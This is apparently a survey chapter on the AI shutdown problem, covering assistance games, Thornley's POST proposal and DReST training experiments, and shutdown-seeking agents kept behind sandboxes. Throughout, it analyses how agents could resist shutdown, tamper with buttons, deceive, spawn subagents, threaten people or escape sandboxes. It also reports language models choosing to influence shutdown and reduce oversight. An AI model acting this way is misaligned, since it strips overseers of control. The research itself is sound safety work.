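If asking has any cost, the tie in the first cell disappears and a certain robot never defers, even to a perfect human.

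The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that also estimated their own uncertainty deferred in some runs, and the choice among three approximations made relatively little difference. This partly answers the objection that exact updating is too hard to compute, but it does not address a robot whose estimate of its own uncertainty is badly wrong.

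Benavoli and colleagues then argue that the robot must allow for incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Suppose an employee is comparing a refund that costs less with one that follows company policy more closely. She cares about both cost and policy but has no fixed way to weigh one against the other. If the robot's designers force her to choose, she may pick one refund today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error, and if it is certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her. The researchers argue that the usual method of training language models on human preferences has this flaw because it makes people pick one of two answers.

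Their remedy is to let people say that they cannot rank two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. If the human makes no errors, no other action is then better than deferring. But the robot may be unable to rank another action against deferring, and the model does not require it to defer in that case.

### Putting the shutdown command first

Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as a special case of the same game. Each option has two parts, a task outcome and whether the robot is on or off. The human's message includes a command to stay on or shut down. The robot should never block a shutdown the human has commanded or cause one she has not, and her preferences about tasks should not depend on whether the robot is on.

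The last requirement means that the robot's utility is a sum of one term for the task and one for being on or off. The second term has to depend on the command, because a fixed preference for being on or off would give the robot a reason to block or cause shutdown. The simplest version gives the robot a bonus γ for being in the commanded state:

utility = task value + γ if the robot's state matches the command, and task value alone if it does not.

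A robot might fail to learn this from examples. If its training data omit the command, it will learn to prefer whichever state people chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the bonus and letting the robot learn only the task values.

No finite bonus is large enough for every case. Suppose each task is worth 10 and the bonus γ is 100. The robot would shut down rather than finish one more task, but it would block shutdown to finish eleven, because 110 is more than 100. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the robot would then value good and bad task outcomes equally, since ∞ + 1 and ∞ + 2 are equal.

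The solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares options by whether they match the command and compares task values only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can then make up for disobeying. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which is that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount.

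This robot's obedience no longer depends on the human knowing more. It would shut down even if it were certain the command was a mistake, which avoids the problem of fully updated deference. But the command is fixed before the robot first chooses, so the model leaves out manipulation. If the robot could influence the command, it could match either one perfectly, so it would prefer whichever led to better task outcomes.

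Strict priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never kill anyone and so refuses to drive, because every journey carries some risk. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for it, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. But a robot that cannot be certain of shutting down would still give up any amount of useful work for a slightly more reliable off switch.

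## Agents with no preference between trajectories of different lengths

The robot in an assistance game obeys because it expects the human to know something it doesn't. Another approach is to train an agent that has no preference about how long it runs, so it has no reason to fight shutdown even if its goals are wrong. Thornley developed this approach after proving three theorems about why agents with more ordinary preferences tend to interfere with a shutdown button.

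### Why a preference about the button leads to interference

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements are narrower than corrigibility as Soares and colleagues described it.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the probability of a press is 30, 10 and 90 per cent respectively. The choice affects only these probabilities, not what happens after a press or without one.

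The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts it would do or get next.
3. It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent to moving probability from one to the other.
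5. Its preferences are transitive. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers running on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. In outline, the proof starts from assumption 2, by which the agent treats leaving the button alone as a 70 per cent chance of running on, and preventing the press as a 90 per cent chance. By assumption 3, tampering with the button makes running on no worse. So, by assumption 6, an agent that prefers running on prefers the 90 per cent chance.

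This theorem assumes that tampering takes no time or resources, but in practice it does. Thornley's third theorem covers that case for any agent that is at least minimally patient, meaning that it would sometimes accept less now to get more later. In some cases, such an agent will give up part of its goal now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Since useful agents need patience, there is a trade-off between usefulness and safety.

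Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist for designers, who have to make an agent violate at least one assumption to be sure that it will leave the button alone. An agent that violated assumption 2 could not plan even one step ahead, and one that violated assumption 6 could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Utility indifference violates assumption 1. Training an agent to dislike tampering violates assumption 3, but Thornley doubts that developers could confirm that the dislike was general and strong enough, because tampering can take so many forms.

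### What changes when someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad objects that the first theorem concerns only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request can change that preference by giving the agent evidence, as in the off-switch game.

A request also makes assumption 3 less plausible, because an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between complying with the request and tampering with the button after receiving it. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of that standard and still not cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it.

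This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence that future AI systems will resist shutdown. It is a weaker objection to using the theorem as a checklist, since respecting people's requests is one way to violate assumption 3. The objection's strength also depends on the agent's goals. An agent that cares only about making paperclips may learn from a request to stop that people dislike its plans, but that gives it no reason to expect fewer paperclips if it carries on. Thornley's proposal is meant as a fallback for agents like this one, whose training has given them the wrong goals.

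### Why indifference is fragile

Thornley's second theorem shows why designers cannot simply make an agent indifferent to shutdown. It keeps assumptions 1 and 5 and adds completeness, the assumption that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts is indifferent between a short trajectory in which it discovers three facts and a long one in which it also discovers three. It prefers a long trajectory with four facts to a long one with three. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it must then prefer the long trajectory with four facts to the short one with three, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown if that would let it discover one more fact.

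If the agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long trajectory, there are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. The chips don't make them prefer the mint to pistachio, because they never regarded the two flavours as equally good.

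*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. Indifference and an incomplete preference can both lead to a random choice, so a single choice cannot distinguish them. If one option then improves slightly, an indifferent agent will choose it every time, whereas an agent with an incomplete preference may still choose at random.

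### From POST to neutrality

Thornley's proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent satisfies POST if

1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
2. it lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

A POST agent's lack of preference is more extreme than in the ice cream example, where most people would choose pistachio if the shop put something horrible in the mint. Making a trajectory better or worse never leads a POST agent to prefer one length over another, so it would choose at random between a short trajectory in which it discovers one fact and a long one in which it discovers a million.

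Thornley argues that such an agent need not decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because an agent in the real world chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. Resisting might mean a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at the first step and a 99 per cent chance at the second, while allowing shutdown reverses these probabilities. Both lotteries include trajectories of both lengths, so POST allows a preference between them.

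The argument that the agent will prefer to allow shutdown needs several premises besides POST:

- **Lotteries.** The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley derives this from POST and three further conditions, and suggests that developers could also train it directly.
- **No zero probabilities.** A competent agent never gives a possible length zero probability, because no later evidence could then change its mind. All its real choices are therefore between lotteries with the same set of lengths.
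- **No costly shifts.** If an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it will not pay to move probability from one to another.

Together, these premises imply neutrality. If two lotteries include the same lengths, and the first is better at some length and at least as good at every other, a neutral agent always chooses the first, whatever probabilities the lotteries give to each length. The proof divides each lottery into parts, one for each length. The agent has no preference between parts of different lengths. The last premise rules out choosing the second lottery, because that would mean accepting a worse result at some length merely to shift probability between the parts.

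In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip.

| Option | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown gives the agent one more paperclip than resisting would, whether it stops early or late.

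The argument depends mainly on the premise about costly shifts. Thornley defends it with the example of a shop that picks an ice cream flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours would not bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Thornley and colleagues add that an agent harms itself if it leaves a choice to chance when it could decide without losing anything, and then gives something up to change the odds. They think training would probably remove such behaviour, but concede that these arguments are somewhat speculative.

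The premise does not follow from having incomplete preferences. The robot that Benavoli and colleagues describe has several utility functions, and a common rule for such agents is to prefer one option to another only if every function gives it higher utility. Suppose one function adds a large bonus for stopping late and another adds one for stopping early. In the table, resisting then scores higher on the first function, and allowing shutdown scores higher on the second. An agent following this rule would have no preference between the two and might resist half the time. POST therefore protects people only if training also produces the right attitude to gambles.

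### When a neutral agent might still resist

Thornley needs two more premises to show that a neutral agent never resists shutdown. The first is that the agent, when choosing among more than two options, never picks one if it prefers another that is available. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is better for the agent's goals at some trajectory length and no worse at any other. He argues that this almost always holds, because the agent could spend the time and energy needed to resist on its goals instead.

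An agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths can still block its own shutdown by accident. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

It can also fail because surviving an attempt to resist is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose the agent in the table believes that if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting then gives it 0 paperclips if it stops early and 10 if it stops late, compared with 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown. Neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths, so neutrality does not settle the choice.

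A stronger condition does settle it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, call this condition Neutrality+ and credit Thornley with deriving it from POST and other conditions. Let v(X | l) be the agent's own utility for lottery X given that the trajectory has length l. If X and Y include the same finite set of lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y when

Σ<sub>l</sub> v(X | l) > Σ<sub>l</sub> v(Y | l).

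The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in this formula, so the agent behaves roughly as though it were certain that it could not affect them. It can therefore invest, for example by giving up one paperclip now for a machine that will make five more later if the agent is still running. But if v counts paperclips, the agent that takes survival as evidence scores resisting at 10 and allowing shutdown at 4, so it resists.

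Thornley replies that surviving after barely trying would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put as little effort as possible into resisting, and would probably fail. In his example, a feeble attempt lowers the chance of early shutdown only from 90 to 89.99 per cent. This is less reassuring if some effective method also takes little effort, such as sending one persuasive email.

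### Obedience, subagents, deception and changes of goal

In Thornley's theorems, pressing the button shuts the agent down automatically, so the theorems assume obedience. In practice, a button might only send the agent a message. If the agent loses nothing by ignoring the message, neutrality does not require it to obey. The designer must then either build a button that works without the agent's cooperation or separately train the agent to obey.

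POST does not guarantee that an agent's subagents will shut down either, according to a comment beneath the online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. A POST agent will create subagents if they help it enough at every trajectory length. The comment gives two reasons for optimism. First, exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and creating a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a training process that people could notice. Second, a POST agent would not use resources to hide its subagents to avoid an early shutdown. The first reason is weaker if the agent can hire a system that someone else has already trained.

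The same applies to deception. A neutral agent will not give up paperclips to hide evidence that might lead people to shut it down. It may still lie to a supplier to get more wire, because more wire means more paperclips at every length. If the same lie also makes shutdown less likely, neutrality gives the agent no reason to refrain. POST also includes nothing like Carey and Everitt's requirement of caution. A neutral agent could dismantle a town's water pumps for their metal, as long as it did not give up paperclips to make itself harder to shut down.

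Changing a running agent's goal is harder still. Suppose people want a paperclip agent to make staples instead. However long the agent runs, the change means fewer paperclips, so the agent may have a preference against it and accept some loss to prevent it. People can avoid this conflict by shutting the agent down and then building one with a different goal, which is how Thornley expects them to respond when what they want changes. This works only if the old agent treats shutdown as the end of its trajectory. If it regards the new system as a continuation of itself, it has the same reason to resist.

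### Exploitation and the pressure to complete preferences

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the fact-finding agent is due to have a long trajectory with four facts, and someone offers it a short trajectory with three facts instead. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. For the same reason, it may then accept an offer to swap the short trajectory for a long one with three facts, even though it could have kept the long one with four. If it accepts each offer with probability one half, it makes both trades a quarter of the time. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

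Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by resolving never to accept an option that is worse than one it has already given up. After the first swap, it would refuse the second. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because they think past choices should not affect which of two options an agent prefers now. Thornley answers that a designer only needs an agent that can behave this way, whether or not the behaviour counts as rational.

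A related worry is that an agent might protect itself from money pumps by completing its preferences, deciding in advance exactly how many extra facts make up for a shorter trajectory. It would then have a preference between most pairs of short and long trajectories, and so a reason to influence the button. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan, so money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences.

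That shows that an agent could keep its incomplete preferences, but not that training would preserve them. An agent that sticks to a plan also refuses the long trajectory every time after the first swap and keeps the short one. On the behavioural definition, this is a preference between trajectories of different lengths, so the agent may satisfy POST at first and violate it after a few trades.

### A reward that discounts repeated choices

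Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that make the same choice every time, because in the standard setting some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum reward. To avoid this, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

They place the agent in the same environment many times in a row. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. The agent cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose in earlier runs. In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

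λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1;
- a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length in this meta-episode;
- k is the number of available lengths;
- m is the highest total value of coins that the agent could collect at that length.

Dividing by m makes the best result at every length worth the same. The factor in front lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen more often than its fair share, and raises the reward for one it has chosen less often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one nine times in a row. If it collects everything on the tenth run, its reward is 0.62 if that run is long and 1.61 if it is short.

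An agent with a memory could alternate between lengths and earn 1 + 1.054 = 2.054 over two runs. Without a memory, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.949 = 1.949, while one that chooses each length half the time earns 2.001 on average, the most it can expect without a memory. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any meta-episode with more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

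### Measuring neutrality and usefulness

The researchers score agents on two measures. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how unpredictable the choice is:

Neutrality = −Σ<sub>l</sub> P(l) log<sub>2</sub> P(l).

This measures random choice between lengths, so it is distinct from neutrality in the earlier sense of being unwilling to pay for a different length. The Usefulness score is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" depends on the length it has chosen:

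Usefulness = Σ<sub>l</sub> P(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l].

Here C is the value of the coins collected, and the maximum is over all policies.

Thorstad considers a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent that chooses each length half the time has a Neutrality score of 1 bit, the highest possible with two lengths. An agent that chooses one length 90 per cent of the time scores −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

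Suppose that the agent can collect at most 1 coin in two steps and 10 in five.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always five steps, collects 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Five steps 90% of the time, collects the maximum | 0.47 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Each length half the time, collects the maximum | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Always two steps, collects 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always five steps, collects 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

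The first four policies have perfect Usefulness scores, although one collects ten times as many coins as another. The last policy has the lowest Usefulness score but collects 9 coins, more than the evenly split policy.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST in 2024 on very simple agents, which learned a separate table of action probabilities for each small grid. In the main grid, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a delay button. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs. The ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time and then collect the most valuable coin, worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 if they did and one worth 2 if they did not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents did.

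DReST depends on m, which developers may not know for a complex task. Thornley and colleagues therefore tested it without dividing by m, in a grid where the agent could collect a coin worth 1 at one trajectory length and a coin whose value they varied at the other. With λ at 0.9, the Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At a score of 0.5, the agent chooses one length about 89% of the time and the other about 11%, so a rough estimate of m keeps the choice random but may leave it far from even.

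These agents faced only the grid they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, built from designs the networks had not seen. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained each agent for 100 million steps. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
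| PPO, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents' random choice of length generalized imperfectly to new grids. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time and the other 21% in every grid would have a Neutrality score of about 0.75.

The DReST agents' higher Usefulness scores surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had scored higher on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that random choice stopped the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely. The DReST agents did not necessarily collect more coins, because Usefulness compares each agent only with the best possible result for the trajectory length it chose.

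### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of grids. In 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times. They then gave it the option of influencing a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight. The DReST model did this in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained with an ordinary reward. The 47 per cent is hard to interpret, because a model that had learned to pick at random would produce about the same result.

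A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result at each of two trajectory lengths. They then tested the models on 500 prompts that offered a chance to give something up in exchange for a later shutdown, a choice that was absent from the training prompts.

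In one of these prompts, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30 and 70 per cent, which lowers the scores to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score at each trajectory length, so a neutral model should decline.

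| Model | Neutrality score | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.009 | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.998 | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.709 | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.999 | 23% | 0% |

Since the averages fell well below 50 per cent, the training did more than make the models choose at random. This is evidence for Thornley's prediction that training for POST also encourages neutrality. But a neutral agent would never choose the costly option, whereas these models still gave it a probability of 23 to 30 per cent. They would often choose it if a developer sampled their answers in the usual way.

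The researchers also varied how influencing shutdown affected the score. As the theory predicts, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised its score at each length, and did so about half the time when it left the score unchanged. The second result shows why the premise that resistance always lowers the score matters, since without it an agent may often resist. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would have raised its score at each length. That may be safer, but it suggests that Llama had learned to avoid such options in general.

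In all these tests, a model picks from a short list that states the probabilities and scores. An agent working on a real task would have to recognise for itself that an action affects its shutdown. The researchers plan to test DReST on agents that use computers and browse the web.

### The cost of not preferring longer trajectories

Thorstad's main criticism of POST is that longer trajectories are often better, because an agent can use the extra time to do more good. He compares the POST agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a POST agent does its best at each length but ignores its own influence on the length. In the game that can last two or five steps, it chooses each length equally often however many coins the longer game offers, so there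 is no limit to how many coins it can forgo.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose a different measure because maximising expected coins would require the agent to prefer the longer game, and an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test it. Their finding that DReST agents learn quickly does not answer Thorstad, because it concerns how much training the agents need, not how much they achieve afterwards.

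How much an agent loses in practice by having no preference about how long it runs depends on who decides the length. It loses nothing if people set the length, but it could lose a lot if it is supposed to ask for more time when a task needs it. One of the training prompts offers a policy memo that scores 7 by the default deadline or 10 with extra time, and a model that satisfies POST perfectly asks for the extra time in only half of cases.

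The drawback also depends on what counts as shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot has to stop work to recharge. If a flat battery ends its trajectory, recharging reduces its deliveries at every trajectory length, and the only other effect is to make a longer trajectory more likely. A neutral robot doesn't value that effect, so it would not recharge. If the designer instead treats a flat battery as an idle period within the same trajectory, the robot loses deliveries by running out of power, so it has an ordinary reason to recharge.

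## Agents whose only goal is to be shut down

A POST agent has no preference about how long it runs, whereas Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. By Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers shutting down will reliably try to bring it about, and the proposal relies on this tendency. Designers prevent the agent from shutting itself down, so it works for people because they will let it shut down afterwards.

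### Keeping shutdown out of reach

The proposal also needs barriers that keep the agent from shutting down until it has done its work or developed a dangerous capability. For example, designers who are worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once the agent has completed enough tasks. The agent then has to do the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down. Designers could also put the shutdown procedure on a website if they don't want the agent to reach the internet, or put the button outside a robot's locked room if they don't want the robot to get out.

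*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks immediate shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Getting useful work from such an agent therefore depends on the barriers that keep it from shutting down immediately.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying capability would let the agent out, and the shutdown button is just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Conitzer also considers giving the agent a secondary goal, such as being helpful, to pursue if it cannot shut down. The agent would then work without being promised anything. But if its training had taught it to complete every objective, it might put off shutdown until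 it had finished the secondary one.

### Three claimed benefits

The first claimed benefit is that shutdown is an easy goal to define, and easier than human flourishing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining it as computing use below some threshold, and giving the agent a large reward during training whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal would work for any task, because designers would need to change only what the agent must do to be shut down.

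The second is that the agent has less reason to keep securing its goal after reaching it. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it has made at least a thousand paperclips and 0 otherwise. After making a million, it may be 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but making more or counting again could still make it slightly surer. If it maximises expected utility and never completely rules out failure, it will keep using resources indefinitely. An agent that has shut down cannot do this, and it cannot wrongly believe that it no longer exists, because it must exist to believe anything.

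However, if the agent fears that people would respond to a failed shutdown attempt by blocking further ones, it has a reason to overpower them before it tries. Goldstein and Robinson reply that pressing the button straight away is more reliable, because people might stop the agent while it was trying to overpower them. That depends on how capable the agent is. If the button works 99 per cent of the time, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of overpowering people should press it at once, but one with a 99.9 per cent chance should overpower them first.

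The third benefit is automatic shutdown if a dangerous capability appears. An ordinary tripwire has to catch an agent that may be trying to avoid detection, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to set it off. The barriers may, however, give the agent a motive to develop dangerous capabilities. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that this motive is stronger than in other agents, since such capabilities help with most goals. They also expect a shutdown-seeking agent to use these capabilities only to shut down.

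Conitzer describes two problems that could arise with the tripwire even if the agent behaves as intended. People might come to depend on an agent that works for years and then finds a way to shut down, so he prefers barriers that an agent either gets past at once or never gets past. People might also respond to each shutdown by restarting the agent behind a stronger barrier, until it could do serious harm before it could get past the barrier.

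### Agents whose rewards are always negative

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had already proved a related result about AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no computer could run exactly. They define death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and takes no further actions. The probabilities that such an agent assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as its estimated probability of death:

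L(h, a) = 1 − Σ<sub>e</sub> ν(e | h, a).

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, e is what the agent observes next, including its reward, and ν is the agent's model of its environment. For an agent that maximises reward, death is provably equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

An agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take an action that leads to certain death if there is one, because death is worth 0 and everything else is worth less. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value.

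*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that shows why the sign of the rewards matters. At each step, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 that has a one-half chance of ending the agent before it receives the reward. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the risky policy becomes the better one. This happens because the reward for death stays at 0. Subtracting the same constant from every reward, including that one, would not change which policy is better.

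Goldstein and Robinson mention negative rewards as a possible way to build in the shutdown goal more deeply than by rewarding button presses. But the theorem does not model people, barriers or useful work, and it does not restrict how the agent brings about its end. Martin and colleagues warn that such an agent would pose a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Wyeth and Hutter question whether the shortfall in probability should be interpreted as a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to match, and suggest that the shortfall could equally be treated as ignorance.

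An agent that has to learn about its environment may wrongly conclude that its shutdown button doesn't work. Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent becomes more confident that it is safe as it keeps surviving risky actions, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose a shutdown button works half the time, and the agent begins by thinking it equally likely that the button works half the time or never. After five failed presses, the agent sees only a 1 in 33 chance that the button works at all. A shutdown-seeking agent might then try a more destructive method, so the safe method has to be very reliable.

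### What a theorem would need

Goldstein and Robinson offer a philosophical argument, not a theorem. To prove that a shutdown-seeking agent is safe and useful, one would have to define at least four things:

- **Shutdown.** A limit on computing use may miss work that the agent has moved to other machines. The definition also has to distinguish pressing a button from destroying the building that houses the agent.
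- **Permanence.** An agent that wants a temporary shutdown may set up defences to protect itself while it is off. One that wants a permanent shutdown may try to make sure that nobody can restart it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, writes that a suitable utility function must not lead an agent to take over all the matter in the universe to make certain that it stays off.
- **The barriers.** A theorem would need to specify which capabilities are dangerous, and show that each lets the agent shut down before it can do harm.
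- **The same agent.** The definition has to settle whether copies, retrained versions and subagents count as the agent that is supposed to shut down.

Conitzer sketches an informal theorem about the barriers. It describes each AI system by a list of capability levels and assumes that, for every dangerous list c, there is a list a with lower levels such that:

1. a is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
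2. developers test a system with levels between a and c before they build anything stronger;
3. that system immediately escapes and presses the button;
4. the developers then stop building stronger systems.

Therefore, nobody ever builds a system with capabilities c, because the developers would already have stopped. The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions, which Conitzer calls rather strong. If the only exit is a hacking puzzle that requires level 5, a system with level 9 in persuasion and level 2 in hacking could be dangerous but unable to get out. The designers would need a second exit that requires persuasion, and another for every other dangerous skill.

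### Causing harm in order to be shut down

The main objection is a proof by Soares and colleagues that an agent will accept a loss to have its button pressed if it values shutdown enough. Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will. A harmful act would lower the task's value by 1 but raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent. If shutdown is worth c, behaving well is worth 9 + 0.1c and causing harm is worth 0.9 + 0.9c, so the agent causes harm if c is above about 10.1. An agent that values only shutdown gives no weight to the task, so for any positive c it does better by causing harm, unless working offers at least as good a chance of shutdown.

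Threats are also more attractive to a shutdown-seeking agent than to most others, because being switched off in response would achieve its goal. An agent that threatens people to get money for a paperclip factory risks being switched off, which would stop it making paperclips.

Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as one example of the general difficulty of designing barriers. They argue that shutdown lets designers fail safely and try again. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing images until someone turns it off, the designers can change the next version so that doing this no longer serves its goal. One method is to shut the agent down slowly, reducing its computing power until it is almost off and too weak to manipulate anyone or hasten its own shutdown. They think the manipulation objection is decisive only if someone can show that effective barriers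 are impossible.

Slow shutdown could deter threats, but only if the agent expects people to use it. Suppose a task takes a year and always leads to shutdown, while a threat gets an immediate full shutdown with probability f and otherwise leads to a slow shutdown that never ends. An agent that values shutdown in a year half as much as shutdown today will do the task only if f is below one half. If it values the later shutdown a tenth as much, people have to refuse immediate shutdown in response to more than 90 per cent of threats. A more patient agent is easier to deter, but it has more time to prepare before shutting down, which is why Conitzer wants shutdown to be quick.

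Reducing the agent's computing power would stop harm that needs its continued attention, but not a bomb on a timer. People could give in to every threat immediately, which might prevent the harm, but the agent would then have little reason to work. Trying again is reasonable if the agent has only produced a disturbing picture, but not if it has carried out a mass poisoning. No one has proved that good barriers are impossible, but that gives an operator little reason to trust a particular set of them.

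Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process, then switching to agents with other goals for real work. They acknowledge that the agents doing the real work would then lack the tripwire. The tests would also be weak evidence about these later agents, which might have reasons to avoid shutdown that the earlier ones lacked.

### Failures that the authors concede

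An agent that is rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. It could then disconnect the button from the shutdown mechanism so that it can keep pressing it. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, which excludes both disconnecting the button and shutting down by destructive means. But even if a designer specifies this goal, training may still produce a different one.

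Training might also produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible. Such an agent needs somebody to restart it after each shutdown, so it has a reason to protect itself and gain control of its on switch. Goldstein and Robinson consider this kind of agent particularly likely to entrench itself.

An agent that counts all its copies as itself could be even more dangerous, because it might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy was off. If the agent instead regards a copy as a different agent, it can reach its goal while the copy keeps running.

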